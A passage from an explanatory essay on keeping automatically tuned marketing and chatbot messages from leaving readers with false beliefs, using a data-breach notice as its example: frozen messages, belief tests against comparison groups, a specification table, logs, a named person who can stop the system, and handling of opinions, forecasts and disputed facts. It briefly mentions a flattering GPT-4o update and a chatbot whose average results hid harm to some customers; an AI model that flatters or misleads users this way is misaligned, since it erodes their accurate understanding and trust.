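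A company could use simulated readers to discard bad drafts, then test the remaining ones on people. Human annotators largely agreed with the simulated interpretations in Li and colleagues' study, but other simulated audiences have been far easier to sway than real ones. The company should not train the model on the results of the human tests, or those tests will gradually lose their value as an independent check.

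These approaches work only if the text doesn't change after testing. The company should freeze each complete message that passes and let the software send nothing else. A bandit algorithm can still shift customers between frozen versions. The software may fill in a customer's name, but a message with a new subject line or reordered paragraphs needs another test, because parts approved separately can mislead when combined.

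When the company freezes a message, it loses some of the speed that made continuous tuning attractive. A frozen message can also become false. For example, "every affected system but one" is wrong once engineers repair the last system. When the claims record changes, every message that relies on the old fact should therefore be withdrawn.

A chatbot writes new text for each person, so its operator can't freeze the message. The operator can instead freeze the model and its instructions, test a random sample of conversations for accuracy, and repeat the test after every update.

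### What a specification must settle

"All messages must be accurate" leaves the important decisions to whoever runs the loop. A usable specification makes them in advance. For the breach, it might look like this:

| Decision | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which facts matter | The four known facts, and anything customers need in order to protect themselves |
| Who chooses the questions | Someone whose pay and targets don't depend on reassurance |
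| What the comparison groups read | Nothing beyond news of the breach, or a plain account by the security team |
| How much false belief is tolerable | 5 points above no message and 10 above the plain account, for each question |
| What the log contains | Every version, its scores, all its belief tests and who received it |
| Who can stop the system | A named person outside marketing, who needs nobody's permission |

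The choice of questions deserves the most care, because it is the easiest part to manipulate. A company that asked only about passwords could get message A through the test without breaking any rule. Someone who wants customers to be well informed would start with what customers might do differently if they knew the truth. A customer who knows that thieves have her address will be more suspicious of letters, so the test should ask about addresses.

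The wording of the questions also matters, because a question like "Are you aware that one system is still unrepaired?" reveals the answer. A neutral question may still make readers suspicious, but it does so in every group, which is one reason to compare groups instead of looking at a single percentage.

The tolerance should apply to each question separately. If the company averaged results across questions, it could offset a false belief about repairs by teaching people the exact number of stolen records. The tolerance should also apply to important groups of customers, because an overall average can hide harm to a few people, as it did with Williams and colleagues' chatbot. Testing small groups separately takes more readers, so the company has to decide beforehand which groups are most at risk.

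The log must include failed tests, or nobody can tell whether a message passed on the first attempt or the twentieth. The log also lets the company send a correction to the people who received an inaccurate message.

Finally, the person responsible for stopping the system needs real authority to do so. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. An automatic rule can help. If a belief test is overdue, the software could go back to sending the plain account until somebody runs one.

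### Opinions, forecasts and disputed facts

A belief test needs questions with right answers, and many messages are about matters that have none.

**Opinions** are the easiest of these to handle. People draw factual conclusions from them, and the test can check those conclusions. A survey can't settle whether "We take your security seriously" is true, and a claims filter would find nothing in it to check. But if the sentence makes readers more likely to think that every system is safe, the test will detect that. Similarly, a campaign is entitled to argue that a tax is unfair, and its test can leave out fairness and ask people who pays the tax and how much.

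**Forecasts** can be checked against the evidence behind them before the outcome is known. Suppose the company's engineers think there is a 60% chance of finishing the last repair by the end of the month, and an announcement says, "We expect to complete repairs this month." If readers in the belief test put the chance at 90% on average, the announcement has made the forecast sound more certain than it is. The claims record should therefore contain the engineers' estimate, its date and their reasons. The company can later compare its forecasts with what happened. If repairs given a 60% chance are on time only a third of the time over many announcements, the engineers' estimates are too optimistic, which a test of the wording can't detect.

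Disputed facts are harder to handle. Two security firms might disagree about whether the attackers have already sold the addresses. The record can state what each firm found and how strong its evidence is, and the test can include a question about whether the matter is settled. A message fails if it leads readers to think the favourable view is the only one.

Somebody still has to decide which disputes are genuine. A company could move an unwelcome finding from the list of facts to the list of disputes by paying a consultant to doubt it. A fairer rule would require evidence for the doubt and leave the decision to the person who writes the questions.

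Political opponents dispute nearly everything, and neither side would trust the other to choose which facts to test. A campaign could limit its test to matters both sides accept, such as official figures, the text of a bill or a candidate's recorded remarks. This test would miss many misleading claims, but it would catch a message that left voters wrong about what a bill says.
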